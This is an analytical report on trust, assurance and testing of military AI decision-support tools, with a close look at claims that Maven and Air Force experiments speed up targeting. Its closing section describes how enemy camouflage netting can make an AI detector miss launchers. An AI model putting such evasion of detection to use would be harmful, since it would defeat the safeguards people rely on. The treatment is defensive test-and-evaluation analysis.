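# Trust and assurance for military and intelligence AI, and their effect on decision speed

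## What assurance means and where it takes time

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in satellite images, summarise intercepted messages, rank possible targets and draft plans. They adopt it largely to decide faster, since software can sift far more material than a staff can read. An officer who acts on the output still needs grounds for thinking that the output is correct, that no enemy has tampered with the system and that somebody can stop it. Assurance is the evidence and argument that justify relying on a system for a stated use under stated conditions. Gathering the evidence takes time, partly before a unit receives the system and partly while a decision is pending.

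### Trust and the evidence for it

Trust is an attitude, and people can hold it for bad reasons. An analyst may trust a system because its display is polished, without ever having seen an error rate. *From Reliability to Fit* (Pfaff, 2026), a US Army War College commentary, distinguishes this psychological trust from trustworthiness, which depends on the properties of the system itself. Assurance should connect the two by giving the user reasons that other people can inspect.

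American aircrews trust a new aircraft from the start because the test community has earned that trust over seventy years, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF is the Department of the Air Force). Crews tend to treat trust as a yes-or-no matter. AI has no such record, so the committee recommends thinking in terms of "justified confidence", which grows or shrinks with the evidence from design work, tests and use.

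The committee takes its definitions from David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research centre. Tate calls a system assured when the relevant authorities have enough justified confidence in its trustworthiness to authorise its use in specified contexts. A system is trustworthy if it dependably does its job and avoids doing harm when employed correctly, and if the people who work with it will dependably employ it correctly. Under the second condition, an accurate detector is not trustworthy if tired operators regularly misread its display.

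Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how well a system performs in the case at hand. Suppose a detector finds 95 of every 100 armoured vehicles in open desert and 60 of every 100 under trees. A calibrated user relies on it in the desert and sends a second drone over the forest. A user who knows only the average, 77.5 of every 100 if the vehicles are split evenly between the two, will trust it too little in the desert and too much under trees.

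Pfaff, drawing on the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that fails often keeps its users alert. A good record strengthens automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Improving the model therefore does not by itself make its users better at judging when to trust it.

Most of the evidence comes from testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). Testing collects data on what the system does, and evaluation compares that data with what the system should do. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it suits the mission. A detector could meet the accuracy figure in its contract on clean images and still be useless to a unit whose drones send back blurred, compressed video.

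### Whose trust counts

Tate's account also considers whose trust a given decision requires, which public discussion of "trusted AI" usually leaves out. In *Warfighters, Not Engineers, Decide What AI Can Be Trusted*, Plummer (2025) distinguishes three groups inside the Pentagon whose trust might be needed. Engineers and programme managers look for technical assurance: resistance to data poisoning (an enemy corrupting the data a model learns from), formal laboratory tests and independent verification. Lawyers, political appointees and compliance officials want a system that can explain its output, keeps a human involved and works with allies' equipment. Operators want a system that is easy to use and keeps working on a bad network in the field.

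Commanders have a different problem, which Pfaff describes as whether it is prudent to act on a particular output. A laboratory score can inform that decision but cannot settle it. The National Academies add that policy-makers who approve a high-risk system before deployment need to know its boundary conditions, its likely failures and the consequences of those failures.

Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official now at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, thinks the operators' definition should take precedence. He wants Congress to make an operator trust assessment a formal milestone before production or deployment. He worries that otherwise engineers will produce secure but brittle systems, and compliance officials will produce systems that mainly ensure somebody can be blamed.

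This is partly right, since a tool that soldiers refuse to use protects nobody. But adoption measures soldiers' attitude to a tool, and they can adopt one that is wrong. Plummer partly concedes this, because he would ask whether a system works on degraded networks, reduces mental load, fits into a command post without an engineer's help and fails gracefully, all of which are properties for TEVV to examine. He does not ask directly how often the output is false. His proposal seems stronger as a demand for more realistic evidence than as a case for accepting confidence in place of evidence.

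### Four properties a system should have

The US government's current vocabulary for assurance comes from the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets policy for AI in national security. It directs the armed forces and intelligence agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and it defines each term.

Reliability is "the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". If the requirement is to find armoured vehicles in daytime drone video from a set height, a reliable detector does so consistently from flight to flight.

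Robustness is the ability to "maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including circumstances "outside intended operating conditions". The same detector is robust if it still works over snow, through smoke, or when the enemy drapes netting over the vehicles. Testers can work through a list of conditions for reliability, but nobody can list every circumstance that a war will produce. Robustness testing therefore ends only when somebody decides to stop it.

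Steerability means that people can "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it works towards the objectives they set. A planning staff might instruct a language model to propose only courses of action that fit the rules of engagement, the orders governing when military units may use force. A steerable model keeps following that instruction throughout a long exchange, even when an impatient user pushes against it.

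Controllability means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action" when needed. For example, a watch officer has control if they can notice that a ranking tool has begun to flag ambulances, then withdraw the tool or restore an earlier version.

The White House set no thresholds in these definitions, such as a failure rate that would make a system unreliable. It gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days to draw up the standard TEVV methods. The wording on control is also weaker than many readers will assume. Taken literally, it covers correcting a system after a harmful outcome as well as stopping it beforehand, and it does not require a person to approve each action.

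### Kinds of system

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends options, and a person decides. One example is the Maven Smart System, US command software built by Palantir that combines intelligence sources and supports targeting. An autonomous weapon, once somebody has activated it, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. A person using decision support can still catch a bad recommendation, given the time and the means to check it. Because an autonomous weapon attacks without that check, preventing wrong attacks depends on prior testing and on limits on where and when units may use it.

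US doctrine treated targeting software as decision support well before large language models arrived. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which governs how American forces choose and strike targets, encourages commanders to automate steps where they can but warns them against relying on automation for expertise. In its example, one machine passes a weather forecast to another, and the end user does not know whether a forecaster has reviewed it. The commander still formally makes the decision, but takes a risk on information that is wrong or out of date.

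An analyst can in principle check an image-recognition model's labels by looking again or sending another sensor, and can add any mistakes to the next round of training. Pfaff thinks the ordinary standard of reliability works well enough for such models. He thinks it works poorly when a language model proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy will do, because nobody can know in advance whether the answer is true. Even the outcome may not settle the question, since a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. He borrows a distinction from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King between puzzles, which have right answers, and mysteries, which do not.

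Whether reliability is the right measure depends more on the task than on the type of model. When a language model summarises ten intercepted messages, a reader can check the summary against the messages. When a commander asks the same model what the enemy will do tomorrow, the answer is a forecast. For the second kind of task, Pfaff would replace reliability with "fit", meaning whether people and machines together represent the situation well, reason to plausible explanations and revise them as events come in. This describes good staff work reasonably well, but the commentary gives no scale for measuring fit and reports no trial of it, so a testing office could not yet use it to accept or reject a system.

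### The targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the sequence from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into six phases, and the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) bases a ten-day course on them. The phases can overlap, and staffs may carry out some steps at the same time.

Suppose an image model flags a warehouse as a possible ammunition store. In phase 1, before anyone considers the building, the commander sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets. In phase 2, analysts assemble a folder on the warehouse. Intelligence agencies may then vet it by checking that the building is what the analysts think it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because that would strain the agencies and draw analysts away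 from the risky cases. A board or similar body then validates the target by confirming that it meets the commander's guidance and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

In phase 3 the staff match weapons to the target and estimate the collateral damage, meaning the expected harm to civilians and civilian property. Trained and certified personnel normally make the estimate. Under doctrine, the decision cannot rest on a number alone. If the expected harm exceeds the theatre's criteria, the decision goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. In phase 4 the commander approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets.

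Phase 5 is the strike, which in fast-moving cases has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Positive identification happens in the "fix" step and means identifying the object from observed characteristics, such as its appearance, its electronic emissions or its response to a friend-or-foe signal. In the "target" step the staff validate the target again, resolve any restrictions, estimate collateral damage and obtain approval to engage. Phase 6 is an assessment of the damage and of whether to strike again.

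Legal review has no phase of its own, but a military lawyer must be immediately available, and the doctrine calls for commands at every level to consult one. The lawyer mainly helps determine whether the warehouse is a military objective and whether attacking it would be proportionate. To be a military objective, the warehouse must contribute effectively to the enemy's military action, and destroying it must offer a definite advantage. The attack would be disproportionate if the expected civilian harm were excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. If it later becomes apparent that the enemy has emptied the building and it is no longer a lawful target, the attacking force must cancel or suspend the attack.

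An image model mainly helps find the warehouse. Its label may also be used in the positive identification, and an error there affects everything that depends on it. For example, a careful damage estimate for an ammunition store is of little use if the building is a school.

Planned strikes pass through the whole cycle. Dynamic targeting deals with opportunities that arise during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, though the staff may know less about the target before they strike. For the most urgent cases, such as a ship carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise coordinating and deciding as much as possible in advance. The commander settles what counts as such a target and how much risk to accept, and the staff rehearse, so that the final decision can be made quickly.

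An intelligence report goes through a similar chain. An analyst gathers material, assesses each source and drafts a judgement with a stated level of confidence. A reviewer then tests the reasoning before the report reaches its reader. The source check roughly corresponds to positive identification in targeting. If a language model wrote the draft, the analyst also has to confirm that each cited report exists and supports the sentence that cites it. However, intelligence officers generally do not have the power to approve strikes. When agencies vet a target, they clarify the risk and uncertainty for the commander, who remains free to strike.

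### Fielding time and decision time

Fielding time runs from when a system or model becomes available to when a unit or agency begins authorised use of it. Performance testing and security approval lengthen it. Security approval ends in an authority to operate, which is a responsible official's formal acceptance of the risk of running the system on a given network. Decision time is how long a single decision takes after information arrives. Human review, source checks, damage estimates and legal advice lengthen it.

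The National Academies describe a strict order for testing aircraft, in which developmental testing checks the design against its technical specification, and then representative crews use the aircraft in operational testing under conditions close to combat. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. Full operational capability often comes several years after the first unit can use the system. The National Academies committee concluded that this process fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions that its training data did not contain and will need retraining. Each retrained model then needs evaluation, so every update takes time to field. In 2023 the committee found that Air Force operational units had neither the trained people nor the equipment to monitor, retrain and recertify models.

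Arguments about "speed" can easily confuse fielding time with decision time. The White House's complaint that bureaucracy slowed AI adoption is about fielding time, while Pfaff is writing about decision time when he discusses deciding faster than an enemy. Plummer moves from one to the other, starting with slow procurement and ending with adversaries seizing the initiative. The two are connected, since software that never arrives cannot shorten any decision, but they require different remedies. Cutting three months from security approval does not speed up decisions at a headquarters that already has the software, and removing a lawyer from the targeting cell does not get the software delivered sooner.

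Throughput, the number of decisions completed per hour or day, is a third quantity, and AI can raise it in one part of the chain without raising it in the rest. Suppose a legal adviser needs ten minutes per target and a staff nominates 60 targets a day. Reviewing them takes ten hours, a long shift for one person. If software lets the staff nominate 180 a day, reviewing each day's targets takes 30 hours. Each review still lasts ten minutes, but with one adviser the queue grows daily and decision time grows with it. The headquarters then has to find two more advisers, send fewer targets for review or shorten each review.

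## How much time AI saves in military decisions

Most public claims that AI speeds up military decisions concern the Maven Smart System. These claims measure different things, including the size of a staff, the number of recommendations it might handle in an hour and the number of targets that forces hit in a day. The US Air Force has also timed crews with and without AI tools. Those tests give better evidence about decision time, though only on simulated problems.

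### From data feeds to weapons

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to have AI scan drone video, because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded far more than its analysts could watch. The Maven Smart System is the command software that grew out of the project. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It draws on official demonstrations, journalist Katrina Manson's book about the project, and unpublished Palantir documents.

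The software first gathers data. The version at Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters for US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024. These can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Analysts used to consult separate systems for them, sometimes working from printouts. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was the project's founding director, says that staff spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. He is not a neutral source, but his estimate suggests that software could save the most time in gathering data.

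Computer-vision models then search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels. In March 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the next step. He registered a detection with three mouse clicks, and it then moved into the targeting workflow, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*.

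For each target, the software proposes aircraft or other assets that could strike it and ranks them by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The operator compares the options and picks one. In the Army's version, the request then goes to the chain of command for approval, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024). After the strike, the operator watches the result through the same interface. Staff can therefore use one program to build a list of targets, each paired with a weapon. Stanley said people previously moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems.

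Language models came later. Palantir's software passes users' questions to a model, which so far has been Anthropic's Claude. Sean Batir, a former Maven technology chief, told Manson that such models can look for patterns over time in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action.

AI saves most of its time in finding objects, collecting data about them and passing that data from one office to the next. Someone still has to establish that a building is a military objective, and a commander still has to approve the attack.

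Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS infers that it would have roughly 80,000 a year later, but this may be well off because it extrapolates from a claim by the supplier, Palantir, that the number doubles every six months. All US combatant commands now use the software, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). The ceiling on Palantir's contract rose from $480 million in 2024 to nearly $1.3 billion a year later. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a programme of record, which gives it a formal place in the budget.

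### What the tempo figures count

The best-known productivity figure comes from Scarlet Dragon, the exercises in which the Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven system. Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported that a cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff. She and her colleagues interviewed people involved in the project and watched one exercise.

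This comparison shows a saving in labour, but not that any single decision took less time. Probasco gives neither the number of targets processed per hour nor an error rate for either cell. The newer cell was also working against practice targets in an exercise. Some of the hundredfold reduction in staff probably comes from twenty years of improvements in networks and mapping software, which would have helped the 2003 cell too.

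Army leaders then set a larger ambition of 1,000 decisions an hour, which Probasco described as a hope. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, still called it a "vision". Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, still called it a goal in August 2026. However, Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presents the same number as an existing capability, crediting the Maven software in service with nominating up to 1,000 targets.

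The Army's wording covers targets dismissed as well as chosen, so a staff that looked at 1,000 objects and rejected 950 would have met the goal. If a cell of 20 people divided the decisions equally, with one person making each, they would have 72 seconds per decision.

Whitworth also said that one unit's targeting cell had cut the time from sensing a target to engaging it from hours to minutes. This claim is about decision time and is probably the most relevant official figure on Maven, but it comes from one cell in one exercise, and he gave no exact times. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reported that he gave a much smaller figure for routine intelligence work, where computer vision had helped analysts sort through 40 per cent more imagery in a year.

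The claims grew with the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*. Kane and Chaudhry write instead that Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in that time. Caine's figure mainly measures the work of aircrews and missile crews, not how fast staff and software generated the targets.

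Caine also called the campaign "the culmination of months and in some cases years of deliberate planning" against that set of targets, so staffs had probably found and vetted much of the list long before the first day. Maven may have helped to update and order the list and match weapons to targets. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials credit the software with identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose weapons. Even so, the first day's total is poor evidence that anyone can make 1,000 targeting decisions from scratch in a day.

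Writers also compare that day with different baselines. CSIS calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. That baseline seems to be fewer than 100 targets a day, a figure that Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, repeats from Manson's reporting. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 Iraq invasion. The White House's *America’s Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026) quotes a claim of "twice the air power" of that opening, which doesn't necessarily mean twice as many targets.

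The tenfold and twofold comparisons are hard to reconcile. If 1,000 targets a day is a little more than double the pace of 2003, American forces opened that war at nearly 500 a day without Maven, so the limit without it cannot have been fewer than 100. Perhaps the lower figure describes how many targets one staff could develop in a day. Either way, the comparisons mix the effect of the software with the effects of more aircraft, more munitions and longer planning.

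Central Command's running totals better show what set the pace. The early totals come from two American local broadcasters, WDEF (*U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*) and WFMD, and the later ones from two editions of CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026). The daily rates below are approximate, because most of the totals are minimums.

| Time since the start | Targets struck so far | Targets per day since the previous row | Source |
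|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 | IANS |
| 48 hours | over 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| 72 hours | over 1,700 | 450 | WFMD |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |

On the second day the pace fell to about a quarter of the first day's, though the staff presumably had the same software. This suggests that the prepared list and the available aircraft and missiles mattered more than how fast Maven could nominate targets. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor (2026) how the system had performed.

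The totals also combine very different kinds of target. Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC* (2026) notes that a "target" may be a single missile battery or a whole command facility, and that the United States has published no detailed list that outsiders could verify. The first day's strikes included one on a school in Minab, so the totals don't measure how many decisions were correct.

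The highest figure, 5,000 targets a day, also goes back to Manson's reporting. An unnamed NGA official told her that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Starting from 100 targets a day, those multipliers give 5,000. Hvylya writes that American forces were hitting that many, while GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) describes the system as processing that many. The official totals fit the second account much better. Central Command added about 4,300 targets in the ten days after the first 72 hours and about 5,000 in the next sixteen days, which practically rules out 5,000 strikes in a single day. The figure is best read as the software's throughput, and nobody has published how many of those 5,000 targets a person reviewed or how many were correct.

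### The Air Force's timed experiments

The Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) comes closer to measuring the time saved. It compares how battle managers, the personnel who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, work with and without software. At each sprint, several companies and one team of military programmers had about two weeks to build tools for one narrow step of planning. The three sprints of 2025 used simulated combat and took place at unclassified sites in Las Vegas.

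In the first, in April 2025, the crews had to work out which actions toward something on the battlefield, such as attacking, rescuing or resupplying it, were possible, permissible and desirable. They played one scenario with their existing tools and then similar ones with the prototypes. The Air Force's release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell sevenfold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". It gives no times in minutes and no error rate. Since the crews worked without the prototypes first, some of the improvement may have come from practice.

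The second sprint, in July 2025, was about choosing the best weapon for an identified target. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software gave recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams. Two suppliers each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. The release says the software was as accurate as people. It also reports that 70 per cent of recommendations were valid in one case, and projects that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90.

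Major General Robert Claude, who helps lead the programme, gave a more sober account in September. The software had produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff had produced three in about 16 minutes. But he added that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster, counting plans per minute. It was 120 times faster if measured by the time taken to finish a set of plans.

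His example, in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, was a plan that assigned an infrared-guided weapon in cloudy weather. Cloud can block infrared, so the weapon might well miss. An officer could easily approve the plan, because the same weapon might suit the target on a clear day.

Checking can use up most of the time saved. Suppose an experienced officer needs one minute to check each AI-generated plan. Ten plans then take ten minutes, compared with 16 minutes for the staff to produce three of their own, assuming the staff's plans need no further checking. If each check takes two minutes, the AI plans take 20 minutes and are slower than the staff's. The officer could stop after the first few good plans, but the remaining plans would then add nothing.

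The third sprint, in September 2025, produced the strongest result for AI, because the best tool beat people on both quality and speed. The task was to write whole courses of action, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The tools took under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's plans met that standard. People under pressure evidently produce many unusable plans too, which may explain how the second sprint's software could match human accuracy and still produce unusable plans.

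Colonel John Ohlund, who runs the programme, listed several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training, such as protecting a disabled ship, so 48 per cent probably understates what a practised staff would achieve on familiar work. The company with the best tool reformatted the whole briefing package so its software could read it, and the one-minute figure presumably excludes that work. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

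Another problem with the 97 per cent figure is that the simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff entered airfield closures and delays by hand. The third sprint was therefore a weak test of the mistake that had spoiled plans in the second.

In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps: deciding what to do about a target, matching a weapon to it and adding the supporting forces. Captain Adam Sochia said in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and, with the tool, could complete five or six in that time, or roughly one every ten minutes. This is one officer's account, with a week of practice between the two attempts. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the data analysis was still under way (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026). Henley's release on the latest sprint, *DAF accelerates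 joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, claims faster work but does not give times or the share of plans that were valid.

### Why a faster search saves less than it seems

A tool was 120 times faster at one step, but the gain was five- or sixfold when several steps and a human crew were involved. Although the experiments are not strictly comparable, a drop like this would be expected from simple arithmetic.

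Suppose a staff spends 60 minutes on each target: 40 on search, 15 on vetting and 5 on approval. If software makes the search ten times faster, the search takes 4 minutes and the whole process takes 24, which is 2.5 times faster. Even if the software found targets instantly, vetting and approval would still take 20 minutes, so faster search alone cannot make the process more than three times faster.

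Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. In the example *p* is two-thirds and *s* is 10, which gives 2.5. As *s* grows without limit, the result approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 3.

Vetting and approval took a third of the original hour and take five-sixths of the new 24 minutes. A second tenfold improvement in search would save only 3.6 minutes. Cutting vetting from 15 minutes to 10 would save 5, bringing the total to 19 minutes, less than the 20 that would remain if search were instant. Managers who want more speed will therefore look next at the checks, whether or not those most need changing.

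Vetting also limits throughput. If one team works at each step around the clock, the faster search raises the number of candidates from 36 to 360 a day, but the vetting team can handle only 96, so output rises less than threefold.

The calculation assumes that the steps run one after another. American doctrine allows staffs to overlap some of them, in which case the saving depends on which step finishes last. The saving also depends heavily on *p*. Cukor's 97 per cent described only analysts' time, not the approval and legal review that follow. If it described the whole process, the maximum speed-up would be about 33 times, and Whitworth's "hours to minutes" would be believable. Ohlund's planning framework suggests a much smaller saving, since writing courses of action is only one of its 13 steps. If each took equally long, removing one would save about 8 per cent. No one has published a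 breakdown of real targeting time, so the size of Maven's overall effect remains uncertain.

### When a faster tempo helps

*Sensing the Threat* (2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, argues for speed on the grounds that "the side that sees first, decides first". It says sensors now generate more imagery in a day than the whole Cold War enterprise processed in a year, so no workforce can keep up unaided. Worry about rivals adds to the case for speed. A US defence intelligence official said in 2024 that both the Pentagon and China's armed forces want to use AI to attack large numbers of targets "swiftly and at scale", SpaceNews reported.

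The argument is strongest for targets that move. If a missile launcher leaves its shelter for 30 minutes to fire, the 60-minute process in the example will always be too slow to hit it, while the 24-minute process leaves 6 minutes for the strike. For such targets, even a modest time saving can determine whether a strike is possible. The time saved matters much less for a bridge or a headquarters that analysts have studied for years.

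There is little evidence that tempo determined any outcome in Iran. The White House reported in the first days of the war that Iran's ballistic missile launches had fallen 86 per cent since the opening day. The drop is consistent with fast strikes having destroyed the launchers, but also with Iran having fired much of its ready stock or saving the rest. Even if the bombing did reduce launches, the figure would not show how much of that effect came from AI.

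The usual reply is that speed has value only if the output is correct and the force can act on it. On correctness, the Air Force's numbers are less damaging to AI than they first appear. If 70 per cent of ten plans are valid, the staff gets seven good plans in eight seconds, more than it would have written in a quarter of an hour. But somebody has to check the plans to find out which seven are good. A planner loses only a minute by discarding a bad plan, whereas people can die if a commander approves a wrong target. Outsiders cannot make even this rough calculation for Maven in Iran because, as Kane and Chaudhry point out, there is no public record of how many of its identifications were right.

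Forces must also be able to act on a decision in time. In the launcher example, a 24-minute decision comes too late if the nearest armed aircraft is 15 minutes away, and the remedy is to keep an aircraft closer. Munitions also run short. Stanley said in September 2026 that the Pentagon had to get better at fitting its operations to a 90-day view of its stocks, a weakness the war had exposed, Defense One reported. During the first month, American forces mostly struck between 250 and 450 targets a day. A system that can process 5,000 gives such a force many more targets than it can attack, and the surplus is useful mainly if it helps commanders choose better ones.

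## Testing whether a system performs well enough

A headquarters can safely use software that nominates thousands of targets only if it knows roughly how many of the nominations are wrong, and in what conditions. It learns this mainly from performance tests. Most tests take place before a unit receives the system, but staff can also use the results later to decide how carefully to check each output.

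### From a requirement to a limit of use

Suppose a headquarters wants software that finds mobile missile launchers in drone video. "Find launchers quickly" is too vague to test, so the programme office has to set measurable requirements. In the Air Force's traditional process, as the National Academies describe it, the office writes a master plan with thresholds, objectives, evaluation criteria and decision points. A threshold is the lowest acceptable result, and an objective is the result the office hopes for. For the launcher tool, the threshold might be to detect 90 of every 100 launchers and mistake no more than 1 of every 100 other objects for a launcher.

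The numbers should depend on the consequences of an error. A launcher that the system misses may fire its missile. A false alarm wastes a minute if an analyst catches it, but may lead to deaths if nobody does. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational tests of AI, directs testers to use an assessment of mission risk to guide how much they test.

The testers then need images, which the manual divides into four sets. Developers teach the model with a training set and adjust its settings with a validation set. After training, developers and testers both measure the model on a shared test set. The testers also keep an independent test set, which shares no images with the other sets and which the developers never see. It should resemble real operations and include some faulty inputs and some conditions that the training data lacked.

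Keeping test data secret matters because developers tend to improve whatever they can measure. If every launcher in the images shared with developers stands on the same gravel lot, a model can score well by learning to recognise gravel. Testing it on images from other places would reveal the mistake.

Incorrect image labels distort tests as well as training. If labellers have marked 5 of 100 launchers as lorries, a perfect detector will appear to make five mistakes. The journalist Katrina Manson told The Wire China that Project Maven's first labellers were volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the imagery. The NGA now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

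The next stage is developmental testing, for which a Department of Defense guidebook (2025) advises measuring average and worst-case performance separately. To measure the average, testers can vary height, light and camera angle according to a plan, a method known as design of experiments. The plan can miss failures between the chosen conditions because some models are brittle, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a very different output. To find the worst cases, testers try to break the model and use each failure to choose their next attempt.

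Performance can change again when engineers install the model. If a drone's computer is too small for the full version, they compress it, and under the manual, testers should consider how compression affects the results. In operational testing, testers record how often the complete system is right, how often it does something nobody intended, how fast it responds and how much work it can handle. A launcher model that responds in two seconds in the laboratory might still be useless if a weak satellite link delays its alerts by half an hour.

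The most useful result of testing is a statement of the system's limits that a commander can understand. Testers might write, for example, that the tool may be used to direct analysts' attention to possible launchers in daylight video over desert, filmed from below 3,000 metres, but that they have not tested it over snow and nobody should treat its label as positive identification. Cyber testing is separate. Any update to the model can make the statement out of date.

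### How many trials are enough

A tool that works 20 times out of 20 may still be fairly unreliable. Suppose it succeeds in each trial with probability *R*. If the trials are independent, the chance that it succeeds *n* times in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. Testers who want confidence *C* that the reliability is at least *R* keep adding trials until a tool with a reliability of exactly *R* would have only a 1 − *C* chance of passing them all. Setting *R*ⁿ equal to 1 − *C* and taking logarithms gives

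*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

To show 99 per cent reliability with 95 per cent confidence, testers need 299 trials without a failure, because ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) is just over 298. They need 2,995 for 99.9 per cent reliability and 29 for 90 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence means that a tool below the required reliability will pass the test less than 5 per cent of the time.

How long testing delays fielding depends on what counts as a trial. A computer can process 2,995 stored images in minutes. If each trial is a live flight with a crew, and the test range can run ten a week, 299 trials take 30 weeks and 2,995 take nearly six years. High reliability is therefore much easier to demonstrate for a model working on stored images than for the whole system with its crew and network.

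A test that allows no failures will also reject many good systems. A tool that succeeds 99.5 per cent of the time has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The testers can allow one failure, but then they need 473 trials to make the same claim. A programme manager who wants a quicker answer has to accept a claim of lower reliability or less confidence in the claim.

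### Terrain, weather and deception

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the conditions of use. Frames from one video of one launcher are not independent, so 299 of them amount to little more than a single trial. Similarly, 299 successes over desert are weak evidence of how the system will perform over forest. If the testers want the 99 per cent claim to hold separately for every combination of four kinds of terrain, three kinds of weather, and launchers with and without camouflage, they need 299 trials for each of 24 combinations, or 7,176 in all.

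Maven's history suggests that such differences can be very large. Manson told The Wire China that even after the algorithms had become good enough in the desert, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower in the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green. In Ukraine, detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The models could not recognise objects in snow. They also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so they could not help assess damage.

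Suppliers retrained the models on satellite images of the Russian columns heading for Kyiv, and the scores began to recover, but this took time. Manson points out that commanders most want the speed that AI promises in the opening days of a war. A force that has never tested its models in the relevant terrain may therefore lose that advantage in those first days.

Engineers can often extrapolate from tests of ordinary machines. An engine that loses a little power at 2,000 metres will probably lose a little more at 2,500. But the Department of Defense guidebook warns that many machine-learning models make errors that follow no predictable statistical distribution, and that their performance does not decline smoothly at the edge of the tested conditions. A detector might work in light snow and fail almost completely in slightly heavier snow.

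Deception is harder to test for than weather, because the enemy chooses the conditions. Suppose one pattern of netting makes the detector miss a launcher, and it turns up by chance in one scene in 10,000. A random test of 299 scenes has about a 3 per cent chance of including it. If the enemy discovers the pattern and drapes that netting over every launcher, the detector will miss them all, even though its test result was sound for the scenes it covered.

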